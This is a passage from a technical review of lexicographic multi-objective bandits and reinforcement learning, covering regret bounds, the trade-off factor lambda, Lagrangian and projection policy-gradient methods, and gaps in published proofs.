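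| Objective | Most that a survivor can truly gain over $a^*$ | Width of the filter | Most that an action can lose and still survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $2e$ | $4e$ |
| 2 | $4\lambda e$ | $(2+4\lambda)e$ | $4(1+\lambda)e$ |
| 3 | $4\lambda(1+\lambda)e$ | $(2+4\lambda+4\lambda^2)e$ | $4(1+\lambda+\lambda^2)e$ |

The guarantee for a fixed tolerance, which stopped at objective 2, lacked this assumption. In the example for that guarantee, the right action was worth $[10,5,100]$ and the wrong one $[9.96,6,0]$, so λ is $1/0.04=25$. If the first width is again 0.05, the second is 2.55 and the third about 65. Both actions then pass objective 2, and objective 3 removes the wrong one because it is worse by 100.

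The last column of the table contains the factor that appears in almost all the regret bounds:

$$\Lambda_i=1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^{i-1}$$

| λ | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 111 |
| 450 | 1 | 451 | 202,951 |

When a bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplying it by 7 means the learner needs 49 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss, and multiplying it by 111 means about 12,300 times as many. Adding lower-priority objectives does not worsen the bound for the highest-priority one.

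### Bounds for different kinds of bandit

With finitely many actions, the Lipschitz-bandit paper by Xue and colleagues proves a bound of $\tilde O(\Lambda_i\sqrt{AT})$ on objective $i$, which improves on the $T^{2/3}$ of PF-LEX. Its main subject is a continuous range of actions in which the rewards of two actions never differ by more than the distance between them. The bound then depends on the zooming dimension $z$, which measures how many clearly distinct near-optimal actions there are:

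$$R_i(T)\le\tilde O\left(\Lambda_i\,T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}\right)$$

This is $\sqrt T$ at $z=0$ and $T^{3/4}$ at $z=2$. The paper proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve the dependence on λ or $T$ for this class of problems. For two objectives, it also gives a second algorithm that doesn't need to know λ, because it learns which of several candidate values to use. This algorithm's bound has a larger exponent, $(3z+4)/(3z+6)$, which is 2/3 at $z=0$.

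In a linear bandit, each action has $d$ known features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Multiple Trade-offs* gives a bound of $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ for every objective at a fixed λ, which matches the lower bound for a single objective up to logarithmic factors.

In August 2026, *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* extended the method to actions that are matrices of size $d_1\times d_2$, such as pairings of users with products. The expected reward is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the matrix entries, and the weights form a matrix of rank at most $r$. With bounded noise, a known λ and a suitable distribution for initial exploration, the bound is

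$$R_i(T)\le\tilde O\left(\Lambda_i\sqrt m\,(d_1+d_2)\,r\sqrt T\right)$$

The same paper analyses a weighted-sum learner that gives objective $i$ the weight $(1+\lambda)^{m-i}$. Its bound replaces $\Lambda_i\sqrt m$ with $1+(1+\lambda)+\dots+(1+\lambda)^{m-1}$ for every objective. The filter's factor is always smaller for objective 1, but once $\sqrt m$ is included it can be larger for a later objective, although the paper presents it as the better one. For the third of three objectives, the factors are about 12 for the filter and 13 for the weighted sum at $\lambda=2$, and about 192 and 133 at $\lambda=10$.

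In the paper's experiment, which ran for 10,000 rounds including 3,000 of pure exploration, the weighted sum had the lowest regret on objectives 2 and 3. A run took about 4 seconds with the filtering algorithm and 228 with the weighted sum. The paper attributes the difference to the weighted-sum program refitting its estimates to the whole history each round, while the filtering program updates them using only the latest observation.

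### When a lower objective speeds up learning

*Beyond the Lower Bound*, by Xue and colleagues, presents two algorithms for a learner that must keep its regret low and also identify the best action at the end, with a set probability of error.

LexElim-Out finishes objective 1 before starting objective 2, as the planner does in a known environment, and doesn't need λ. Because samples can never confirm an exact tie, the algorithm requires the number of actions that tie for best at each level as an input, and it moves to the next objective when that many remain. The paper compares this to the usual assumption that a single-objective problem has one best action, but knowing the number of ties at every level is a stronger requirement.

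Let $\Delta_j(a)=\mu_j(a^*)-\mu_j(a)$ be the loss of action $a$ on objective $j$. If the learner removes $a$ based on objective $j$, that action adds about $\Delta_i(a)/\Delta_j(a)^2$ to the regret on objective $i$. An action that is slightly worse on objective 1 but much worse on objective 2 therefore adds a lot to the regret on objective 2, because the learner needs many tries to remove it and each try incurs a large loss on that objective.

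LexElim-In avoids this cost by using λ and the widened filter, so that any objective can remove an action at any time. Ignoring logarithms, the number of tries it needs to remove $a$ is the smallest value of

$$\left(\frac{\Lambda_j}{\Delta_j(a)}\right)^2$$

over the objectives on which $a$ is worse than $a^*$. Suppose two actions are worth $[0.50,0.9]$ and $[0.49,0.4]$, and λ is 1. Objective 1 alone would need about $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ tries, but objective 2 needs about $(2/0.5)^2=16$. The known lower bound for single-objective learners does not apply, because such learners see one reward and have no λ.

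Much of this saving comes from the assumption about λ. If the values on objective 1 were swapped, the actions would be worth $[0.49,0.9]$ and $[0.50,0.4]$, the second would be optimal, and the true λ would be 50. A learner told that λ is 1 would still permanently remove the second action after a few tries. Sixteen tries cannot detect a difference of 0.01 on objective 1, so only the assumed value of λ rules out the swapped case.

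LexElim-Out does better when λ is large. In the three-action example, ignoring the same logarithms, it needs about 100 tries to remove c and almost none to remove a, whereas LexElim-In needs $(451/5)^2$, or about 8,100, to remove a. LexElim-In did best in the paper's experiments, which had three objectives and 10 to 30 actions, but λ works out to only 2 there. A single-objective algorithm on the same problem had low regret on objective 1, but its regret on the other two grew in proportion to time.

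### From one decision to many

Xue and colleagues' algorithm for MOMDPs, Lexicographic Linear Reinforcement Learning (LLRL), applies the widened filter in every state. An episode has $H$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted. Every state-action pair has a vector $\phi(x,a)$ of $d$ known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features with unknown coefficients. Any problem with finitely many states and actions fits this model if each state-action pair gets its own feature. Every policy's Q-values are then also linear in the features, so the agent only has to estimate $d$ coefficients for each objective and step.

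After each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step. For every recorded visit to step $h$, it forms a target from the reward received and the estimated Q-value of the next recorded state and action:

$$\hat r_i=r_i+\hat Q_{i,h+1}(x_{h+1},a_{h+1})$$

It then fits the coefficients for step $h$ to these targets by least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients. The fit also yields an uncertainty for each action:

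$$u(x,a)=\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^\top U^{-1}\phi(x,a)},\qquad U=I+\sum\phi\phi^\top$$

The sum covers all visits to that step. In the tabular case, $u$ is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step. All objectives share this uncertainty because every visit returns a reward for each of them.

To choose an action, the agent starts at stage $s=1$ with all actions.

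1. If the uncertainty of every remaining action is at most $1/\sqrt K$, it filters with $e=\beta/\sqrt K$ and picks a survivor at random.
2. Otherwise, if some remaining action has an uncertainty above $2^{-s}$, it takes that action.
3. If neither applies, it filters with $e=\beta\,2^{-s}$ and repeats the checks at stage $s+1$ with the survivors.

In a table, an action passes stage 1 after 3 tries, stage 2 after 15 and stage 3 after 63, so only actions that still look promising receive many tries. The agent repeats all stages on each visit with its latest estimates, so an action that it removed by mistake can return. The multiplier β turns uncertainty into an error bound in units of reward. With $k$ the episode number and δ the permitted probability of failure,

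$$\beta=3H\sqrt{d\,\ln(2mkH/\delta)}$$

The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every objective satisfies

$$R_i(K)\le\tilde O\left(\Lambda_i\,dH^2\sqrt K\right)$$

The square root comes from summing the uncertainties. An action's loss is at most a multiple of its uncertainty, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt i$ after $i$ tries, and the sum of $1/\sqrt i$ from $i=1$ to $n$ is about $2\sqrt n$. For objective 1, the bound has the same dependence on $d$ and $K$ as the best single-objective result the paper cites, and is worse by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

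The theorem is informative about rates, but its constants are too large for it to indicate how long to train. For a table with 10 states and 3 actions, so that $d=30$, with $H=10$, three objectives and $\delta=0.05$, β is about 750 after a million episodes. Even with exact estimates, the first filter cannot remove an action that is worse by 10, the largest possible gap, until the uncertainty is below about 1/150. Because the stages use powers of two, this takes 65,535 tries of every action in a given state at a given step. With the constants in the proof, the bound on objective 1 drops below the largest possible loss of 10 per episode only after about $10^{14}$ episodes.

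### When the linear model is wrong

The second theorem covers a model that is only approximately linear. Each reward may differ from the linear formula by up to ε, and the transition probabilities by up to ε in total. The bound then has an extra term:

$$R_i(K)\le\tilde O\left(\Lambda_i\left(dH^2\sqrt K+\varepsilon\,dH^2K\right)\right)$$

This term grows in proportion to $K$, so it allows a loss of about $\Lambda_i\,\varepsilon\,dH^2$ per episode, however much data the agent collects. With 30 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the permitted loss is about 3 on objective 1, ignoring constants. On objective 3 at $\lambda=2$ it is about 21, which is more than the total reward possible in an episode. The agent must also know $\varepsilon$ to set the widths of its filters. The same term appears for a single-objective learner, but without the factor $\Lambda_i$.

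### Low regret on one objective can mislead

Regret on a lower objective can be negative, because an agent that sacrifices objective 1 may do better on objective 2 than the lexicographically optimal policy. In the three-action example, always taking c gives a regret of 0.1 per round on objective 1 and −45 on objective 2.

Gains and losses on objective 2 can also cancel across rounds. An agent that takes c in one of every ten rounds and a in the other nine averages 5 on objective 2, which is the optimal value. Its regret on objective 2 is therefore zero, although it never takes the right action, b. Its regret on objective 1 is only 0.01 per round, but it grows linearly with time and so eventually exceeds a bound of $\sqrt T$.

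For two objectives in a bandit, λ gives an exact way to combine the two figures. A round can gain on objective 2 by at most λ times what it loses on objective 1. If $L_2$ adds up only the rounds with a loss on objective 2, without subtracting any gains, then

$$L_2(T)\le R_2(T)+\lambda R_1(T)$$

For the agent that mixes a and c, the right-hand side is $0+450\times0.01\,T=4.5\,T$, which is exactly what the agent loses by taking a in nine rounds out of ten. Reporting regret on objective 2 alone would not show any of this loss.

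### Gaps in the proof for MOMDPs

The filter argument is sound for bandits, where an action's value does not depend on later decisions. The proof that extends it to many steps has four gaps. These gaps come from independent checks rather than published findings, and none is an example in which the algorithm fails.

The algorithm's target uses the action that the agent took after a past visit, but the proof uses the action that the current policy would take. These actions can differ if the policy has changed since that episode. Computing the target with the current policy's action in the recorded next state removes the mismatch.

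The confidence bound treats the value estimates as fixed before the agent saw the data, but the agent fits them to the same transitions whose randomness the bound is meant to control. The usual repair is to prove the bound for every value function that the fit could produce, which adds a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The 2020 single-objective bound of Jin and colleagues includes that factor, so the LLRL proof does not establish a better dependence on $d$.

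The last step of the proof has to bound the error in the states that an optimal action would lead to, but it instead sums the uncertainties of the states that the agent visited. If the optimal policy passes through a state that the agent rarely visits, the uncertainty there may be large, and the sum leaves it out.

The trade-off assumption is also much stronger here than in a bandit. It applies to surrogate Q-values, which add the immediate reward to the *estimated* value of the next state. The lexicographically optimal action must remain the best under these surrogate values, and λ must limit the trade-offs among them. When learning starts, all estimates are zero, so the surrogate value is the immediate reward. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 0.5, or continue for a reward of 0 and collect 1 at the next step. It should continue, but stopping has the higher immediate reward, so the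 assumption fails even with a single objective. Standard single-objective algorithms need no such condition because, unlike LLRL, they add a bonus for uncertainty that keeps their estimates from falling below the true optimal values.

Xue and colleagues leave open whether comparable bounds are possible without the assumption. The lower bound for Lipschitz bandits suggests that some dependence on λ will remain, even if the learner does not know λ. But it is no evidence that the optimal action needs to stay best under estimated values, because that requirement has no counterpart in bandits.

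## Policy gradients with Lagrange multipliers

The algorithms described so far learn Q-values and filter actions state by state. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself, so the designer can apply the order to whole policies, improving objective 2 only while the expected return on objective 1 stays at its maximum. Skalse and colleagues do this with Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights that penalise a policy for falling below the level already reached on a higher-priority objective.

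### The policy gradient and the critic

The policy is a formula $\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent repeatedly changes $\theta$ a little in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest. Up to a constant factor, this direction is

$$\nabla J(\theta)\propto\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\,A(s,a)\right],\qquad A(s,a)=q_\pi(s,a)-v_\pi(s)$$

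The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$. In the three-action example, let each action have one parameter and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. If all three are equally likely, the average on objective 1 is 9.967, and the gradient is about 0.011 for a and b and −0.022 for c. Following this gradient makes c less likely and keeps a and b equally likely, so the agent does not have to detect that a and b are tied.

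The advantage is unknown, so the agent trains a critic $V(s)$ to estimate the policy's value. The quantity $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ is then a noisy estimate of the advantage, and it is unbiased if $V$ is exact.

### The Lagrangian

Suppose the policy is already optimal for objectives 1 to $i-1$, and let $k_j$ be the level it reached on objective $j$. The next problem is

$$\max_\theta K_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_j(\theta)\ge k_j-\tau\ \text{ for all } j<i$$

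Here $K_i$ is the function the method maximises for objective $i$, ideally the return $J_i$. The tolerance τ limits the loss in the whole return, so losses cannot build up over many states, as they can when the tolerance applies to each action.

The Lagrangian turns the constraints into weighted terms:

$$L_i(\theta,\lambda)=K_i(\theta)+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_j\left(K_j(\theta)-k_j+\tau\right),\qquad\lambda_j\ge0$$

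The agent raises $L_i$ by changing the policy and lowers it by changing the multipliers:

$$\theta\leftarrow\Gamma\left[\theta+\beta_i\Big(\nabla K_i(\theta)+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_j\nabla K_j(\theta)\Big)\right]$$

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda_j+\eta\left(k_j-\tau-K_j(\theta)\right)\right)$$

The operator $\Gamma$ keeps the parameters within fixed bounds. If the policy's performance on objective $j$ falls below $k_j-\tau$, the multiplier $\lambda_j$ rises until performance recovers. If performance stays above that level, $\lambda_j$ falls towards zero.

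In the three-action example, the policy prefers b to c once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 450, the same threshold as for the weight in the introduction. The multiplier has the same role as that weight, but the agent adjusts it from experience, so the designer does not need to know the threshold.

### Training all objectives at once

Solving these problems one after another would be correct. Skalse and colleagues expect it to be slow when many different policies are optimal for a higher objective. They instead run every update at every step and separate them by their learning rates. The critics use a rate $\alpha$, the policy uses $\beta_i$ for objective $i$, and the multipliers use $\eta_i$. As in Q-learning, each rate needs an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and

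$$\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha}\to0,\qquad\frac{\eta_i}{\beta_i}\to0,\qquad\frac{\beta_{i+1}}{\eta_i}\to0$$

The learning rates, from fastest to slowest, are $\alpha,\beta_1,\eta_1,\beta_2,\eta_2$ and so on. When one rate becomes negligible relative to another, the fast update behaves as if the slow quantity were fixed, and the slow update behaves as if the fast quantity had already converged. Updates for objective 2 therefore change the policy slowly enough for updates for objective 1 to keep correcting it. In a cart-balancing test by Skalse and colleagues, training on the objectives in sequence rather than together made only a modest difference.

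The policy updates for all objectives combine into a single step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\Gamma\left[\theta+\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\nabla K_i(\theta)\right],\qquad c_i=\beta_i+\lambda_i\sum_{j>i}\beta_j$$

With two objectives, the method is a weighted sum in which the weight on objective 1 relative to objective 2 is $\beta_1/\beta_2+\lambda_1$. This weight grows without limit even if $\lambda_1$ stays at zero.

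The learning rates alone would increase it very slowly. With $\beta_1=t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_2=t^{-0.8}$ at step $t$, their ratio is about 16 after a million steps and reaches 450 only after about $2\times10^{13}$. With more objectives, the rates must be closer together, because rates of the form $t^{-p}$ need $0.5<p\le1$ and five objectives need eleven different exponents in that range. On average, neighbouring rates then differ by less than a factor of two after a million steps.

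The pseudocode and the proof use different multiplier rates. The pseudocode switches to $\eta_i$ after objective $i$ has converged, so the multipliers move at $\eta_1$ while the agent is learning objective 2. That is faster than $\beta_2$, but the proof requires them to be slower. Switching to $\eta_i$ one objective earlier gives the order that the proof uses. The program also needs a test for when an objective has converged. If a plateau passes the test, the program records a level $k_j$ that is too low, and the multipliers protect only that level.

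### Lexicographic A2C and lexicographic PPO

The method works with different choices of $K_i$, and Skalse and colleagues study two. Lexicographic A2C extends advantage actor-critic, the method described above, so $K_i$ is the return $J_i$. Lexicographic PPO extends a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy:

$$K_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s;\theta)}{\pi(a\mid s;\theta_{\text{old}})}A_i(s,a)-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta_{\text{old}})\big)\right]$$

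The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This formula gives a useful gradient, but its value is not a return. At the old policy, the ratio is 1, the average advantage is 0 and the divergence is 0, so $K_i$ is 0 regardless of how good the policy is. An implementation should therefore use estimated returns to record $k_j$ and test the constraints.

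### What the theorem and its corollaries guarantee

Theorem 3 in the paper extends a single-objective guarantee to several ordered objectives. It assumes bounded rewards, a policy that is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters, the same form of $K_i$ for every objective, and critics that converge whenever the policy is held fixed. Under these assumptions, if the method reaches a local or global optimum with one objective, up to some error, it also reaches a local or global lexicographic optimum with any number of objectives, again up to some error.

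A local optimum is best only among nearby policies. If the algorithm gets stuck at a local optimum of objective 1 that is not global, it records the value there as $k_1$ and optimises objective 2 nearby, even though a much safer policy may exist elsewhere. The first corollary guarantees only a local optimum, while the second guarantees a global one under much stronger assumptions.

| | Lexicographic A2C (Corollary 1) | Lexicographic PPO (Corollary 2) |
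|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | local | global |
| States | finitely many | a closed and bounded set |
| Actions | finitely many | finitely many |
| Critics | linear in independent features that cannot add up to a constant | two-layer networks able to represent the exact Q-values of every policy |
| Policy | twice continuously differentiable | action probabilities from a two-layer network |
| Visits to states | every state reachable from every other under every policy | no concentration near any plane through the origin |
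| Return | discounted or long-run average | discounted |

Corollary 1's reachability requirement excludes environments with one-way doors and tasks that end without restarting. For discounted returns, the corollary also requires the gradient step for each objective $i$ to include the factor $\gamma_i^t$.

Corollary 2 conflicts with the theorem it relies on because its networks use rectified linear units, whose output has a kink where the input crosses zero, so the policy is not twice continuously differentiable. The corollary takes its single-objective guarantee from Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019). *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* proves that the best policy found in $K$ rounds of a PPO variant approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$. The required width of the policy network grows with $K^6$, which is $10^{12}$ for 100 rounds, before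 constants.

Skalse and colleagues state that the error vanishes as the networks widen if $\kappa>1$. The bound of Liu and colleagues does not support this for a fixed $\kappa$. Leaving out network errors, it limits the shortfall to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|+M\sum_k\kappa_k^{-2}}{(1-\gamma)\sum_k\kappa_k^{-1}}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $M$ depends on the size of the estimates. With a fixed $\kappa$, this tends to $M/(\kappa(1-\gamma))$, which is $5M$ for $\kappa=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Liu and colleagues avoid the remainder by making $\kappa$ proportional to $\sqrt K$. The bound may be loose, since in a problem with one state and exact Q-values the same update finds the best action for any fixed $\kappa$. But a proof for fixed $\kappa$ would need a different argument.

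### The induction

The proof takes the objectives in order and, within each, the learning rates from fast to slow.

1. The critics converge while the policy is effectively fixed.
2. For objective 1 there are no constraints, so the single-objective guarantee applies directly.
3. For objective $i$, the policy has already converged on the higher objectives, so the levels $k_j$ are settled. With the multipliers effectively fixed, the policy climbs $L_i$ and reaches a maximum.
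4. The multipliers then move slowly downhill on $L_i$. Together the policy and the multipliers reach a saddle point, where neither can improve its side.
5. The saddle point solves the constrained problem if there is no duality gap, which is a difference between the best constrained value and $\min_\lambda\max_\theta L_i(\theta,\lambda)$.

For step 5, Skalse and colleagues use a result from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). The proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Every return is a linear function of these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. The best attainable value on objective 2 is therefore a concave function of the level required on objective 1, so the duality gap is zero even though returns are not concave in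 the policy itself. The result depends on the transition probabilities being fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can appear when the agent must prepare for uncertain transition probabilities.

The result also needs Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with strict inequality. No policy can exceed the maximum $k_1$, so this is possible only if τ is positive.

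### How errors spread

The proof gives the final error on objective $i$ as the sum of an error from the policy class and one from the critic for that objective. The tolerance adds nothing because it tends to zero. Unpublished independent checks show that this sum leaves out important errors.

The policy-class term comes from a second theorem of Paternain and colleagues. If the class can match any policy's action probabilities with a total difference of at most $\epsilon$ in each state, and rewards are at most $B$, then the loss is at most $\epsilon$ times a factor that includes the Lagrange multipliers of a problem whose constraints are tighter by $\xi=B\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If $k_1$ is the true maximum and τ is below $\xi$, no policy meets the tightened constraint, so the multipliers are infinite and the bound gives no information. With $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this happens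 when τ is below 0.1.

The bound appears to lack a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it stays in a state and nothing after leaving, and every policy in the class leaves with probability at least 0.0005. With these values of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, the best policy in the class earns about 95.2 instead of 100, while the bound allows a loss of only 0.1.

Even a tiny restriction on the policy class can break a tie. In the three-action example, suppose every parameter $\theta_a$ must lie between −5 and 5. The policy cannot avoid c completely, and it takes c least often when the parameters for a and b are both 5. The best policy in the class for objective 1 therefore chooses a and b equally often, and its return on objective 2 is about 2.5 instead of 5. Choosing b almost always would lower the return on objective 1 by only 0.0000023. A tolerance larger than this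 allows the policy that favors b, but a tolerance that decays to zero eventually rules it out.

Critic errors have the same effect. Suppose an otherwise exact critic for objective 1 rates a at 10.001 instead of 10, and the critic for objective 2 is exact. The policy settles on a and earns 0 on objective 2. The formula in the proof gives zero error on objective 2 because it includes only that objective's critic. In the value-based algorithm, the tolerance absorbs such errors. Here τ serves only to satisfy Slater's condition and then disappears, so nothing absorbs an error that remains. A fixed τ somewhat above the expected critic error is safer.

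### A false step about invex functions

Step 3 needs gradient ascent to find the global maximum of $L_i$. Skalse and colleagues argue that each $K_j$ must be invex, because gradient ascent succeeds on it, and that $L_i$ is then invex as a weighted sum. For a function that an agent maximises, invex means that every point with zero gradient is a global maximum. Equivalently, some kernel $g$ satisfies

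$$f(x)-f(y)\le g(x,y)^\top\nabla f(y)\quad\text{for all }x,y$$

If two invex functions share a kernel, adding their inequalities shows that their sum is invex. This argument fails when the kernels differ, and the sum may then not be invex.

A task with one decision shows this. At each step the agent can stay, which earns 1 on objective 1, or leave, which earns 1 on objective 2 and ends the episode. The discount factors are 0.9 for objective 1 and 0 for objective 2. If the agent stays with probability $q$ each time, its returns are

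$$J_1=\frac{q}{1-0.9q},\qquad J_2=1-q$$

The first always rises with $q$ and the second always falls, so gradient ascent maximises either one from any starting point. With a multiplier of 0.2, however, $J_2+0.2J_1$ is 1 at $q=0$, about 0.68 at $q=0.5$, and 2 at $q=1$. An agent that starts with $q$ below about 0.61 moves to $q=0$ and misses the better policy at $q=1$. Some multiplier causes this failure whenever the discount factor for objective 2 is below 0.9.

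The proof can avoid invexity when all discount factors are equal. As Paternain and colleagues note, the weighted sum of returns is then the return of one combined reward:

$$J_i(\theta)+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_jJ_j(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Big(R_i+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_jR_j\Big)\right]$$

The remaining terms in $L_i$ do not depend on the policy, so maximising $L_i$ for fixed multipliers is an ordinary single-objective problem, and the single-objective guarantee applies. This requires the guarantee to hold for every combined reward, not just the original ones. The errors also grow with the multipliers, as they do with a large fixed weight.

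When the objectives have different discount factors, their rewards can't be combined into a single reward, and the result on the duality gap no longer applies. If the example requires $J_1\ge5$, the agent must stay with probability at least 0.909 at each step, so $J_2$ is at most 0.09. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to stay forever or leave immediately, the expected values of $J_1$ and $J_2$ are 5 and 0.5. The optimal value of the dual problem is the value of this mixture of policies, 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.41.

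This gap disappears in the lexicographic limit if the returns are continuous and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. As τ tends to zero, a lottery can meet the constraint only by putting almost all its weight on policies that are nearly optimal on objective 1. Its value on objective 2 therefore approaches that of a lexicographically optimal policy in the class. Whether gradient ascent reaches the global maximum of $L_i$ remains open. This matters less for a local guarantee, because gradient ascent on a smooth function normally ends at a local maximum regardless of the discount factors.

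### A multiplier that grows without limit

Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$, with returns $K_1=-\theta^2$ and $K_2=\theta$. For example, an agent could pick a number $\theta$ and receive $-\theta^2$ and $\theta$ as its two rewards. A policy over three actions can also have these returns for small positive $\theta$. The first action has probability $\theta^2$ and gives reward $-1$ on objective 1, the second has probability $\theta$ and gives reward $1$ on objective 2, and the third gives no reward.

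The lexicographic optimum is $\theta=0$, the only maximum of $K_1$. With a tolerance, the constraint is $\theta^2\le\tau$, so the best choice is $\theta=\sqrt\tau$. Setting the derivative of

$$L_2=\theta+\lambda(\tau-\theta^2)$$

to zero gives $\theta=1/(2\lambda)$, and therefore $\lambda=1/(2\sqrt\tau)$.

| τ | Best θ | Loss on objective 1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 |
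| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 500 |

No finite weight gives $\theta=0$, because moving from 0 to a small positive $\theta$ gains $\theta$ on objective 2 and loses only $\theta^2$ on objective 1. The trade-off limit from the section on regret is therefore infinite here. The table also shows that an error grows from one objective to the next, since a loss of 0.0001 on objective 1 changes objective 2 by 0.01.

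A problem with finitely many states and actions, equal discount factors and no restriction on the policy behaves differently. In the three-action example, the constrained optimum takes c with probability $10\tau$, and the multiplier is 450 for every τ between 0 and 0.1. It is constant because the gain and the loss from taking c are both proportional to the probability of c, so their ratio doesn't depend on τ.

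Slater's condition gives a general bound on the multiplier. If a policy satisfies the constraint with slack $\phi$, the multiplier is at most the possible gain on the lower objective divided by $\phi$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a bound of this kind, $2/\phi$. In the lexicographic problem, $\phi$ cannot exceed $\tau$, so the bound grows at least as fast as $1/\tau$. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes finding the multipliers as the "relatively simple" part of constrained learning, but it can be the hard part as $\tau$ approaches zero and the order becomes strict.

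### The decay of the tolerance

Skalse and colleagues require the tolerance $\tau$ to shrink faster than the slowest policy rate $\beta_m$. In the example with $\theta$, the multiplier grows too slowly to enforce this tolerance. With $\beta_1=t^{-0.6}$, $\eta_1=t^{-0.7}$, $\beta_2=t^{-0.8}$, $\tau=1/t$, no noise and the correct level $k_1=0$, meeting the tolerance after a million steps requires a total weight of 500 on objective 1. The learning rates contribute about 16 and the multiplier about 1. The parameter $\theta$ is therefore about 0.03, and the loss on objective 1 is about 900 times the tolerance.

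The multiplier in this run never exceeds 2, although the required value grows without bound. The policy still approaches the correct limit, $\theta=0$, because the ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ keeps growing. The proof instead relies on the multiplier settling at a saddle point, which does not happen here. Other rates and tolerances of the form $t^{-p}$ that meet the conditions also leave the constraint unsatisfied at all sufficiently large $t$.

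### Oscillation in practice

Programs often use a fixed learning rate, and a large multiplier can then make the policy unstable. With a fixed policy rate $\beta$ and a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, each step in the example multiplies $\theta$'s distance from its target by $1-2\beta\lambda$. If $\beta\lambda$ exceeds 1, $\theta$ overshoots the target by more at each step. At $\beta=0.01$, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 100, which corresponds to a tolerance below 0.000025. Dividing the combined gradient by $1+\lambda$ prevents the overshoot but slows progress on objective 2. The projection methods of Tercan and Prabhu avoid multipliers.

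A moderate multiplier can also cause oscillation if the policy fully maximises the Lagrangian between multiplier updates. In the three-action example with $\tau=0.05$, the constrained optimum takes b and c equally often, but the maximising policy always takes c when $\lambda$ is just below 450 and always takes b when it is just above. The multiplier rises when the policy takes c and falls when it takes b, so the policy keeps switching between the two actions and never settles on the mixture.

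The task with staying and leaving has a wider cycle. While the agent always stays, it exceeds the required level by τ, so the multiplier slowly falls. Once the multiplier drops below 0.01, the agent switches to a policy of leaving at once and earns 0 on objective 1. The multiplier must then rise above 1 before the agent returns to staying. At $\tau=0.1$ and a fixed multiplier rate, the agent spends about 1% of its training ignoring objective 1. Its average return on objective 1 is 9.9, the required level, so a builder who checks only the average over training will not notice these periods.

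This cycle ends if τ decays as Skalse and colleagues require. The multiplier can then fall by only a finite total amount, and each cycle needs a fall of 0.99, so the agent eventually stays for good. With a fixed τ, a builder should evaluate the individual policy that training returns and save several policies from the end of training, in case the last one comes from the wrong part of a cycle.

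## Policy gradients with projection

A projection method corrects each policy step directly by removing the part of a lower-priority objective's gradient that would reduce a higher-priority objective, whereas a Lagrange multiplier adapts over many steps.

### Projection onto a half-space

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the return $J_i$ with respect to the policy's parameters, and let the agent change the parameters by $\alpha d$. To first order, $J_1$ changes by $\alpha\,g_1^\top d$. The directions with $g_1^\top d\ge0$ form a half-space, and the one closest to $g_2$ is

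$$d=g_2+\lambda g_1,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;-\frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\right)$$

If the two gradients agree, the agent follows $g_2$ unchanged. If they conflict, $d$ is perpendicular to $g_1$.

In the three-action example, with one parameter per action and equal probabilities, $g_1$ is about $(0.011,0.011,-0.022)$ and $g_2$ about $(-6.1,-4.4,10.6)$. Following $g_2$ alone would make c more likely. The projection gives $\lambda=475$ and $d=(-0.83,0.83,0)$, which shifts probability from a to b. Here λ plays the same role as the multiplier in the Lagrangian, but the agent recomputes it from the gradients at every step.

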